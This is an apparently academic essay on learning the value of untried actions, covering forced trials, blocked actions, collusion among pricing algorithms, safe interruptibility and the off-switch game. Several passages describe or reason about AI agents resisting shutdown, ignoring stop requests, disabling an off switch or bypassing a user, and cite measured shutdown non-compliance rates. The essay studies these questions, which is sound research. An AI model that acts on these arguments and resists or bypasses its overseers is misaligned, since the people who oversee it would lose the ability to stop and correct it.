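A forced answer that only reviewers see is fairly safe, but a trial with real users may not be. Suppose there is an even chance that complying with flagged requests is harmless and worth 0.7 points per request, and an even chance that one compliant answer in 1,000 leads to an irreversible disaster. If complying is harmless, switching to it for 2,000 flagged requests a week would gain about 20,800 points a year. There is only an even chance of that, so finding out is worth at most half as much, about 10,400 points, over the first year. A trial of 384 answers would cause 0.19 disasters on average. If each disaster counts as a loss of more than about 54,000 points, the expected loss from the trial is greater than the first-year value of what it would reveal.

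The trial probably wouldn't settle the question either. Even if complying is dangerous, there is a 68 percent chance that 384 answers would produce no disaster. It would take about 3,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. If a disaster is the only sign of the danger, a trial with a 95 percent chance of revealing the danger also has a 95 percent chance of causing a disaster.

### Rating simulated behaviour

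People can often recognise dangerous behaviour in a simulation, so nobody has to carry it out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use this in a method called ReQueST. A network first learns from recorded behaviour to predict what each action leads to, and serves as a simulator. The algorithm then makes up sequences of behaviour τ for a person to rate, by maximising

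J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how likely the sequence is according to the simulator, and J(τ) is how useful a rating would be. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and these labels train a reward model. When the person is satisfied with the reward model, an agent uses it and the simulator to plan its actions.

J takes four forms in turn, favouring sequences on which several reward models disagree, those with a high predicted reward, those with a low predicted reward, and those unlike any rated before. Labelling sequences with high predicted rewards helps to expose mistakes. In a navigation task, the first reward model wrongly extrapolated high rewards past the goal into the far corner, so the algorithm requested a label for that corner and received "neutral".

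The navigation task also had a trap, which agents rarely came near in training but started close to in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents whose ratings came only from real paths failed 75 percent of the time. The conditions were favourable, because a program stood in for the person and the simulator used rules of movement written by the researchers rather than learned ones. When the test began in the same place as the training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse.

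The best value of λ depended on the task. Navigation required λ = 0, which allows impossible jumps to places the agent would never reach. In a car-racing game, unrealistic sequences were hard to interpret, and strictly realistic ones worked best. Learning the value of an untaken action may require unrealistic sequences, because a simulator trained on refusals would assign compliance a very low probability.

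*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. An agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. To provide data for the simulator, contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe. They spent another 10 hours rating simulated clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing. The resulting agent collected two apples on average. A conventional agent learned to collect all three, but fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training, all caused by contractors' mistakes.

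The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process. The new simulator had no data on falling, but the new agent was about as safe because the contractors had given low ratings to being near the edge. This works only if there are visible signs before the danger occurs. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where loosening its grip slightly is enough to break the cup. People must also be able to recognise the danger, which they may not if an AI system has found a subtle way to tamper with its own reward.

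The contractors varied their movements widely, so the simulator had records of most actions. For refused requests, developers would have to simulate the users. *AuditBench* includes tools that have a language model write a user's opening message or follow-up, so reviewers could read full simulated conversations in which the assistant complies. But the ratings would depend on whether the simulated users were mostly nurses or mostly attackers, and developers can't determine the right mix from the assistant's log.

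In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues considered it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, because people change their strategies in response to an AI system. Language models can now simulate fluent users cheaply, but fluency doesn't show that they would respond as real users do.

### Blocking dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues instead let an agent learn in its real environment while a person watches every action. If the agent is about to do something catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe action and replaces the reward with a penalty. The researchers then train a classifier, the *Blocker*, on the person's decisions, and it permanently takes over from the person.

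They tested this on three Atari games, with about 4.5 hours of human oversight each. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused none of the outcomes the researchers had designated as catastrophes. In Road Runner, deaths on the first level fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier Blocker had failed in that game, where dying at the right moment earned extra points. After 16 million frames, the agent found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't intervene.

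The time a person must spend is

(seconds per observation) × (observations per attempted catastrophe) × (examples needed)

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. A trained agent attempts the catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so starting with one would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their version of the method wouldn't scale to more complex environments.

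Blocking an action prevents harm, but the agent's record then contains the overseer's penalty instead of the action's outcome. If developers blocked every compliant answer to a flagged request and recorded a penalty of −1, the value of always complying, as estimated from the log, would be 0.56 − 0.2 = 0.36. This is below 0.56, the worst case on the reviewers' own scale. If the overseer is too cautious, no later record can correct the mistake. The Blocker increases this risk because the researchers set it to stop some safe actions to avoid missing a catastrophe. The log still shows how often the agent attempts a blocked action.

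An agent that has learned from experience that an action is bad may later forget this. As it avoids the action, it gets fewer new examples of the result, and training on other situations can overwrite what it learned. In a comparison where catastrophic actions were not blocked, agents received large penalties for catastrophes but never stopped causing them. A trained Pong agent attempted the catastrophe 0.012 times per episode while it was still learning, and 0.003 times after the researchers switched learning off.

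### Asking a mentor to act

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that an overseer may fail to recognise a disastrous sequence of actions, even if they would never take those actions themselves. In their design, a mentor chooses the action instead of judging the agent's choice.

Their agent keeps a list of possible worlds and updates the probability of each from experience. It takes the most probable worlds until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws a world and a model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities. If the mentor's value in that world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent asks the mentor.

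For a single flagged request, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.9 to a world where complying is worth 0.7, and 0.08 to one where it is worth 0.1. Refusing is worth 0.5 in both. With β at 0.95, the agent considers both worlds, so the worst case for complying is 0.1 and it refuses. With β at 0.8, it considers only the first world and complies. Refusing never changes the relative probability of the two worlds, because it has the same result in both.

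The mentor can break this deadlock. Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to comply or refuse, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent asks only if it draws the first world and a complying mentor, and the random amount is below 0.2, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5 percent, per request. If the mentor then complies and the result is good, the second world becomes less probable, and the agent may start to comply without asking.

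Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a class the designers choose, a high enough β makes the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause that event as low as desired. The designers don't have to know in advance which event is dangerous. The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists, and the calculations are intractable in general.

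The mentor's habits limit what the agent can learn. If the mentor also refuses every flagged request, the agent never sees an example of complying, and each refusal makes the agent less likely to ask the mentor again. The performance guarantee still holds, because an agent that always refuses does as well on these requests as the mentor does.

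## Cooperation that has never been tried

When the assistant complies with a flagged request, reviewers can score the answer on its own. A cooperative move is harder to evaluate because most of its value comes from how other agents respond, and they can respond only if someone makes the move.

### A repeated prisoner's dilemma

In each round of a *prisoner's dilemma*, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting gives a higher reward whatever the other agent does. But these agents play repeatedly, and a reward one round later counts 0.9 times as much.

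The agent and its partner have both defected in every round so far. The partner might always defect, or it might be a copier, which repeats whatever the agent did in the previous round. A copier that started by defecting would have produced the same record as a partner that always defects.

Continuing to defect earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 against either partner. If the agent switches permanently to cooperation, a copier still defects in the first round, in reply to the agent's last defection, so the agent earns 0. After that it earns 3 per round, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Against a partner that always defects, permanent cooperation earns 0, and cooperating once before going back to defection earns 0.9 × 10 = 9.

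| Plan | Partner copies the last move | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep defecting | 10 | 10 |
| Cooperate once, then defect for good | 12.6 | 9 |
| Cooperate for good | 27 | 0 |
| Cooperate once, defect once, then cooperate for good if the partner responded | 26.4 | 9 |

The last plan tests whether the other player is a copier or a constant defector. The agent cooperates in the first round, then defects in the second because it has to make that move before it sees any response to its first. Only a copier cooperates in the second round, so one cooperative move is enough to tell the two apart.

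An agent that runs the test loses 1 point if its partner always defects, but gains about 16.4 points if the partner is a copier. So the test is worth running if the chance of a copier is above about 6 percent. With a discount of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the threshold rises to about 22 percent, and an agent that cares only about the current round should never run the test. An agent whose estimate of the chance starts below its threshold will keep defecting, and because both kinds of partner defect in reply, the estimate never changes.

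The immediate reward from trying cooperation does not indicate its value. In the first round, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting against either partner, so an analyst who scored moves by that round's reward would call cooperating a mistake in both cases. Even the full return from a single cooperative move, 12.6, is far below the 27 from lasting cooperation. Similarly, one forced answer could misrepresent the value of complying throughout.

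With more kinds of partner, one cooperative move may not be enough to identify which kind the agent faces. A partner that waits for two cooperative moves in a row would look like a constant defector after the first. A partner that never forgives a defection would have cooperated indefinitely if the agent had cooperated from the start, but the agent has already defected, so this partner will now always defect, even if the agent tries cooperating.

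### Beliefs that the record never contradicts

Economists call this kind of trap a *self-confirming equilibrium*. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) require each player's strategy to be a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs to be correct about everything that happens during play. Beliefs about what would follow a move that nobody makes can be wrong, because nothing the players see contradicts them. A *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution concept in game theory, requires those beliefs to be correct too.

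Suppose the agent believes its partner always defects, but the partner is a copier. Defecting is the best response if the partner always defects, and every round appears to confirm the belief. The copier has no reason to change, since cooperating with a constant defector would earn it 0 instead of 1. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that knew its partner's strategy would switch to cooperation.

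Two agents that keep defecting because they wrongly believe cooperation would fail behave exactly like two agents in the Nash equilibrium where both always defect. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, note that in two-player games the basic form of self-confirming equilibrium always has the same observable outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Someone watching the agents therefore can't tell whether a false belief keeps them defecting or whether cooperation really wouldn't work.

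With three players, false beliefs can support an outcome that no Nash equilibrium would produce. In an example that Fudenberg and Levine discuss, players 1 and 2 each get 1 if both stay in the game. If either leaves, player 3 chooses between left, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 nothing, and right, which does the reverse. Players 1 and 2 both stay because each expects player 3 to favor the other. At least one of them is wrong, but player 3 never moves, so neither finds out. If both knew the true probabilities, at least one would leave, because left and right can't both have a probability of one-third or less.

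Players can sometimes correct such beliefs without a trial. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) considers players who know one another's payoffs. If players 1 and 2 know that player 3 always earns more from right, both expect player 3 to play right, and player 2 leaves. Knowing the partner's payoffs doesn't help the agent in the prisoner's dilemma. While the agent keeps defecting, its partner earns 1 per round whether it copies the agent or always defects, so the partner's payoffs don't show which strategy it is using.

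### How much experimentation is enough

According to Fudenberg and Levine, outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria can't last if players never stop trying every action at each point that play reaches. Self-interest can be enough to make them do so. In *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine study players who meet at random and learn from their own matches. If the players live long and are very patient, their behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium, because they have a long time to use what they learn from an experiment.

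Players who rarely get to move have much less reason to experiment. Suppose any player who gets to move in round t experiments with probability 1/t. A player who moves in every round experiments about 10 times on average in the first 10,000 rounds, and the average total grows without limit. But a player who moves only when another player experiments will experiment in round t with probability 1/t², which adds up to fewer than two experiments on average, however long the game runs.

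*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003) describes a game in which a false belief prevents cooperation. Three players take turns to pass or drop. If all of them pass, each earns 2. If someone drops, the game ends, and that player earns 1 and the others 0. Player 3 would pass, but player 2 wrongly expects player 3 to drop and so would drop first. Player 1 correctly expects this and drops at once. Player 1 can experiment by passing, but this only confirms that player 2 drops. Player 2 could test the false belief by passing, but hardly ever gets a turn, so even a patient player 2 may not give up a certain 1 for information that might go unused for a long time.

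The title refers to a law in the Code of Hammurabi under which an accused person jumped into the river, and drowning counted as proof of guilt. Only a false accusation could have tested the belief that rivers spare the innocent, and if crime is rare, accusers have few chances to make one.

If the players experimented at a fixed rate, regardless of self-interest, the results would eventually correct player 2's belief. If each player took the unexpected action 1 percent of the time, player 2 would pass in about one game in 10,000. Everyone would learn to pass, but only after a very long time.

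### Pricing algorithms that learn only from the price they charge

In markets, the untried action may instead be defection. Two sellers who both charge high prices are cooperating at their customers' expense, and either could take the whole market by charging slightly less.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two firms that sell the same product, which costs them 2 per unit to supply. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or split equally if the prices match. They pay at most 10, which is the price a monopolist would charge. Each firm's algorithm stores an estimated profit for each of 100 prices and always charges the price with the highest estimate. All the estimates start above any possible profit, so the algorithms try many prices early. They have no memory of past prices and, in the basic version, give no weight to future profits.

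One version of the pricing algorithm updates only its estimate for the price it charged. The other observes the rival's price, calculates what every other price would have earned against it, and updates all 100 estimates. In a Nash equilibrium, both firms would charge 2.03 or 2.13. With full updates, all 100 simulations settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds. When the algorithm updated only the estimate for the price it charged, the simulations took up to 4,600 rounds and settled at a median of 8.34, and none went below 5.06.

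Suppose both firms charge a high price of 8.34 and earn 3.17 each. If one firm cut its price to 8.24, it would earn 6.24. But if its estimate of the profit from charging 8.24 fell below 3.17 in earlier rounds, when the rival charged less and the firm sold nothing, it never charges 8.24 again. Asker and colleagues point out that at such a resting point the estimate for the chosen price is correct, while the others only have to be lower. As before, the false estimate persists because the firm never tests it, but here it keeps the firms cooperating at the high price.

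They also tested algorithms that value future profits and remember the last round's prices, and markets with a third firm. These are the median prices:

| Market | Only the chosen price updated | All prices updated |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, no weight on the future | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Three firms, no weight on the future | 2.84 | 2.13 |
| Two firms, future weight of 0.95 | 10.00 | 6.25 |
| Three firms, future weight of 0.95 | 9.17 | 3.34 |

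When future rounds matter, even full updates leave part of an untaken action's value unknown. The algorithm can calculate what a lower price would have earned in the current round, but not how it would have affected later rounds. Its estimate of those later effects depends on the starting values and any early experiments, and can keep prices well above the competitive level.

Even with extensive random experimentation, prices stayed well above the competitive level. In the most intensive version that gave no weight to the future, the algorithms were still choosing at random 40 percent of the time after 10,000 rounds, when experimentation stopped. They had tried every price at least 48 times, yet the median price was 4.15, about twice the competitive level. One likely reason is that each trial tests a price against the rival's price at the time, which later changes. Final prices were lower,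 between 2.03 and 3.84, when the algorithms also used the economic rule that a higher price never increases sales.

The high prices also depended on the rival. In another set of simulations where the algorithms gave weight to future profits, Asker and colleagues paired algorithms from separate training runs, without further learning. For algorithms that had updated only the value of the price they chose, the average market price fell from 9.08 to about 4.7. An algorithm's good results with its training partner are therefore weak evidence about how it will do with a new one.

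### Why more information can end cooperation

The full updates accurately give the profit a firm would have made if it alone had changed its price in that round, but they don't show what would happen if its rival followed.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) uses an example with two prices, 0.5 and 2, to illustrate the difference between updating the estimates for both prices and updating only the estimate for the chosen price. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 1.25 and leaves the rival with nothing. Once both charge the low price, a firm that switched to the high price would earn 0. If the firms update both estimates, the estimate for the high price therefore falls to 0 and they never return to it. If they update only the estimate for the chosen price,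 the estimate for the high price stays near 1, its value when both were charging it, and they return to that price.

An agent with full updates would have the same difficulty in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each mutual defection, it would correctly calculate that cooperating would have earned 0 instead of 1. It would never learn that lasting cooperation with a copier is worth 27.

Banchio and Mantegazza also calculate how much random exploration it takes to end this kind of cooperation. Two players each have 2 dollars and can invest them in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. With g at 1.8, each ends up with 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. A player who keeps the money while the other invests gets 3.8, so not investing always pays more in a single round. For learners that start with identical estimates and update in very small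 steps, cooperation can last only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The threshold is about 67 percent for g = 1.8, far above the 10 percent or less that is usual in such studies, and about 18 percent for g = 1.2. Below the threshold, some starting estimates lead to cycles in which the players cooperate at least half the time. Occasional defections while the other player cooperates raise the estimated value of defecting until both players switch to it. That estimate then falls quickly, while the estimate for cooperating is rarely updated and stays high, so both switch back.

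Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, reach a different long-run result because they don't assume very small steps. They prove that without exploration, any matching pair of actions can last forever, however cooperative. If both algorithms keep exploring at a constant, very small rate, they end up at the Nash equilibrium nearly all the time. But the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the algorithms give more weight to the future, so cooperation can outlast any realistic simulation. With full updates, cooperation can't last even without exploration. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a similar finding for auctions, where letting algorithms calculate what other bids would have earned prevented collusion.

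*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) studies firms that change their prices at separate random times. Algorithms without memory stopped colluding under this timing because they could no longer move to the high price together, but algorithms that had access to the rival's current price continued to collude.

More information about untaken actions can therefore increase or reduce cooperation. If the agent in the prisoner's dilemma learned how a copier responds to cooperation, it would start to cooperate. When pricing algorithms learn what undercutting would earn, they stop cooperating, and their customers benefit. The firms have little reason to want that information. In the basic simulations, prices fell to 2.13 if even one of the two firms used full updates, so neither could gain by adopting them.

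### Language models in repeated games

Language models differ from these algorithms because they are trained on text about games like the prisoner's dilemma before they play. A model may therefore predict that some partners will return cooperation, even if it has never tried cooperating. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. When a partner changed strategy partway through, the models responded within a few rounds.

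That is evidence of adaptation, but the model can detect a change of strategy that shows up in its partner's moves without experimenting. When the partner copies the model's moves and both have settled into defection, the partner will keep defecting until the model cooperates, so the model has no change to react to.

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that repeated meetings and competition between groups both helped sustain cooperation among agents based on Qwen3 and Phi4. Agents based on a third model, Cogito, were more cooperative overall, possibly because they understood the game less well. A high rate of cooperation is therefore not in itself evidence that a model has worked out how its partner would respond. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between providers and between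 generations of models, so a result for one model may not apply to its successor.

To test exploration directly, experimenters could give a model a long history of mutual defection with an opponent that copies its moves, then count the rounds until the model first cooperates. Repeating the test with an opponent that always defects would show whether the model stops cooperating once it learns that the opponent won't cooperate back. The experimenters would also need to vary the payoffs and disguise the game, since a model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may be repeating advice from its training data.

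## Shutdown compliance and interrupted learning

An agent that shuts down observes nothing afterward, so it can't learn from its own experience what shutting down leads to, however often it does so. By contrast, an agent that tries cooperating once in a repeated game is still playing in the next round and can see how its partner responds.

Suppose operators sometimes ask an agent to stop partway through a task. If it always stops, there is no record of what would have happened had it continued. The agent has many records of continuing when nobody objected, but the operators presumably had a reason for objecting when they did, so these runs may be as poor a guide to the interrupted ones as ordinary requests were to flagged ones. If the agent never stops, it has no data on the effects of stopping, such as the problems caused by half-finished work and the harm that the operators would have prevented.

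Recent models have ranged from almost always complying with shutdown to rarely complying. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 tests of seven models, with non-compliance rates of 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 percent in three settings. The highest rate for any one model in one setting was 11.7 percent. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Schlatter and colleagues found non-compliance rates of 88 to 95 percent for three 2025 models that had no instruction to comply, and 0 to 72 percent once they had one. These rates measure how likely a model is to carry on, not how much good or harm would follow.

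### Who decides what a shutdown is worth

A learning algorithm still needs a value for stopping. Q-learning adds an action's reward to the discounted value of the next situation. After a permanent shutdown there is no next situation, so programmers usually set its value to zero. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step with a discount of 0.9. Carrying on is worth 5 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent loses by stopping. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −5, and the agent gains by stopping as soon as it can. The task is the same in both cases, but the result changes because the missing outcome is valued at an arbitrary zero, as it is with IPS.

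Designers can also choose the value deliberately. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Stuart Armstrong that adds a correction to the agent's utility so that stopping and carrying on always have the same expected utility. But calculating the correction requires an estimate of the value of carrying on, which is the untaken action for an agent that always stops when asked.

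Alternatively, operators can still observe the task after a shutdown, so they could record how it turned out and use that as the agent's final reward. To learn what would have happened without the shutdown, they could let a random draw occasionally cancel a decision to stop a run. The log would then include uninterrupted runs from situations in which operators wanted to intervene, without anyone having to train the agent to disobey.

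### Interruptions that don't bias learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) builds a random draw of this kind into the agent. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to prefer the boxes outside. Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data can also introduce a bias. If operators mostly interrupt runs that are going badly, the remaining runs will overstate average performance.

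Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. Their scheme has three parts: a function I(s) that indicates whether to interrupt in situation s, an upper limit θ on the probability of interrupting, and a policy π_INT that the agent follows while interrupted, such as standing still. The agent's behaviour is then

θI(s)π_INT(a|s) + [1 − θI(s)]π(a|s)

where π is its own policy. They call learning *safely interruptible* if π still approaches the policy that would be best without interruptions, even as θ rises to 1.

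Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, which an interruption may have forced.

In Orseau and Armstrong's test case, with a discount of 0.5, an agent can stay in a first state for a reward of 0.9 per step or move to a second state for a reward of 1. In the second state it can earn another 1, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, staying in the first state is worth 1.8 and always taking the action that earns 1 is worth 2. The latter value falls below 1.75 if at least half of the visits to the second state end in an interruption. Sarsa learns this lower value and stays in the first state, where there are no interruptions, so it has in effect learned to avoid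 them. Q-learning ignores the forced action when it estimates the value of the second state, so it still arrives at 2. Sarsa can do the same if it is changed slightly so that its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

#### Why some trials must go uninterrupted

Q-learning can ignore a forced action only if it has estimated the value of the alternative, which it does from uninterrupted visits. The proof therefore requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often, including in states where interruption becomes ever more likely. This is a positivity condition in which the interrupted behaviour is the logging policy and the uninterrupted optimum is the target policy. The logging policy must keep taking every action that the target policy might take.

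The probabilities must stay above zero and must not shrink too fast. In one version of the scheme, on the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability 1/√n and an interruption fails to take effect with probability 1/√n. With two actions, the agent then takes each one with probability at least 1/(2n). That guarantees an average of about 5 trials of each action in the first 10,000 visits and about 7 in the first million, and the average grows without limit. If both probabilities fell as 1/n instead, the guaranteed average would never reach one trial. The same arithmetic applied to the player who could move only when another player experimented.

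If interruption is instead certain in the second state from the start, the estimate for carrying on there keeps whatever value the programmer gave it. If that value is 0, moving to the second state looks worth less than 1.5, and the agent avoids it. If it is 10, moving there looks worth 6, so the agent does so at every opportunity and is interrupted each time. More experience would correct neither estimate, because the agent is always interrupted before it can carry on.

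These trials require a stop button that sometimes doesn't work. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ limits the probability that the agent is interrupted once someone has pressed the button. With the rates above, up to 10 percent of presses fail on the hundredth visit to a state, and up to 1 percent on the ten-thousandth. That may be tolerable for a robot in the rain but hardly for one at the edge of a cliff, another of their examples. A person who blocks every dangerous action during training, as in the Atari experiments, prevents these trials. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the scheme to several agents and keeps the requirements that nobody interrupt the agents all the time and that θ grow to 1.

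The result also covers only some kinds of learning. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, after making it explore more often so that θ could rise at a reasonable pace. They say it is unclear whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe in this way. Policy-gradient training of language models, which is one such method, seems likely to have the same problem as Sarsa because it scores an action by the rewards that follow, and those depend on any later interruption.

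### The off-switch game

Orseau and Armstrong's agent can't refuse an interruption. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent that could disable its off switch would choose not to. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. It wants to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what U is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The utility is U if the robot takes the action and 0 if it is switched off.

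*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that she would like the hotel and says yes, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no, and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

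Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option, when the human always decides correctly, as

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}

For the hotel, the two terms are 18 and 8 (0.4 × 20), so Δ is 8, the average loss that Alice's veto prevents. Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever Rob thinks the hotel could be either good or bad for Alice. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a cost to an agent whatever its goal, accepts that override can instead benefit an agent that doesn't regard its goal as settled.

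Asking is much less valuable if Alice's answer says little about what she wants. Suppose she approves 60 percent of proposals at random. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Rob should book at once. Neth considers the milder problem of a noisy line that sometimes turns a yes into a no or the reverse. If this happens with probability e, asking is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, which is more than 10 only if e is below about 31 percent. A more confident Rob, who puts the hotel's value between −10 and 90, has much less tolerance for error:

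| Rob's range for the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask, and Alice is always right | Ask, and Alice approves at random equally often | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 6 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 36 | 1.2% |

For a belief about U that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

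Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions closely track U. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it for no reason. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is already fairly certain what it should do, and would learn little from the toddler pressing a shutdown button.

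Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty makes it more likely to wait but reduces the value it produces, because it makes too little use of its information about the human's preferences. Designers therefore can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Where the belief about the human comes from

Rob decides whether to ask Alice based on his estimate of her reliability, which the model takes as given. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), for instance, treats the action's value as a draw from a given probability distribution. If Rob has never asked anyone, he has no record of how people answer.

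His estimate could then stay wrong indefinitely. Suppose he believes that Alice's answers are wrong 40 percent of the time, when the true figure is 5 percent. He values asking at 7.6 and booking at 10, so he books. Asking is really worth 16.7, but his own choices keep him from hearing an answer that might change his mind, much as the agent that expects its partner to defect keeps itself from learning otherwise.

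If Rob did start asking, he would learn about Alice's errors only from the hotels she approved. About 3 percent of approved bookings would turn out badly if her error rate were 5 percent, and about 31 percent if it were 40 percent, so feedback from her stays would soon distinguish the two rates. But when she says no, Rob books nothing and never finds out whether she would have liked the hotel, which is the selective labels problem again. If she often turned down good hotels and seldom accepted bad ones, Rob would see mostly good stays and have no evidence of her mistaken refusals.

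An agent that ignores requests to stop can learn more about whether they are justified than an agent that always obeys. If it scores 0.7 on runs with no request and 0.1 on runs where it ignores one, the requests are evidently informative. The obedient agent never gets the second score, so it may have the right policy without any evidence from its own experience that the policy is right. Its designers have to supply the reason for obeying.

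Information can also come from outside the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who uses market research to estimate what customers want. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates some preferences, which the robot uses to estimate the human's utilities before deciding whether to defer. A language model's training data will include a great deal about why people tell others to stop. But other sources of information can weaken the incentive to wait for the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this decision is the only source of information in their model, and that a robot with another source might disable the switch, get its information there, and then decide for itself.

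#### What training leaves open

An agent may never encounter a request to stop during training. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar suppose that such an agent learns a reward function that gives the right behaviour in the situations it visited but could take any values elsewhere. In a new situation, the agent can either shut down or move to recurring states, which it can keep returning to. If shutdown is best under one reward function, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a recurring state gives another function under which shutdown isn't best, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. With nine recurring states, every function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If all the functions that fit the training are equally likely, the probability that the agent shuts down is therefore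 at most one in ten.

Thorstad objects to the assumption that they are equally likely. Trained models generalise from similar cases, and one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one. He also argues that a request to stop is evidence, since people who urgently want to shut a system down probably expect something bad to happen if it continues. An agent that cares about the result should therefore change its estimate of the value of continuing.

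Thorstad is surely right that trained networks don't fill gaps at random. But his reply relies on shutdown requests being similar enough to situations covered in training. This is a smoothness assumption like those used for the bounds on flagged requests, and a training record without shutdown requests can't confirm it. Thorstad himself accepts proposals to include ample experience of shutdown requests in training.

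### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human with a clear line to the robot may not be enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

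| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the user even though they have the same goal.

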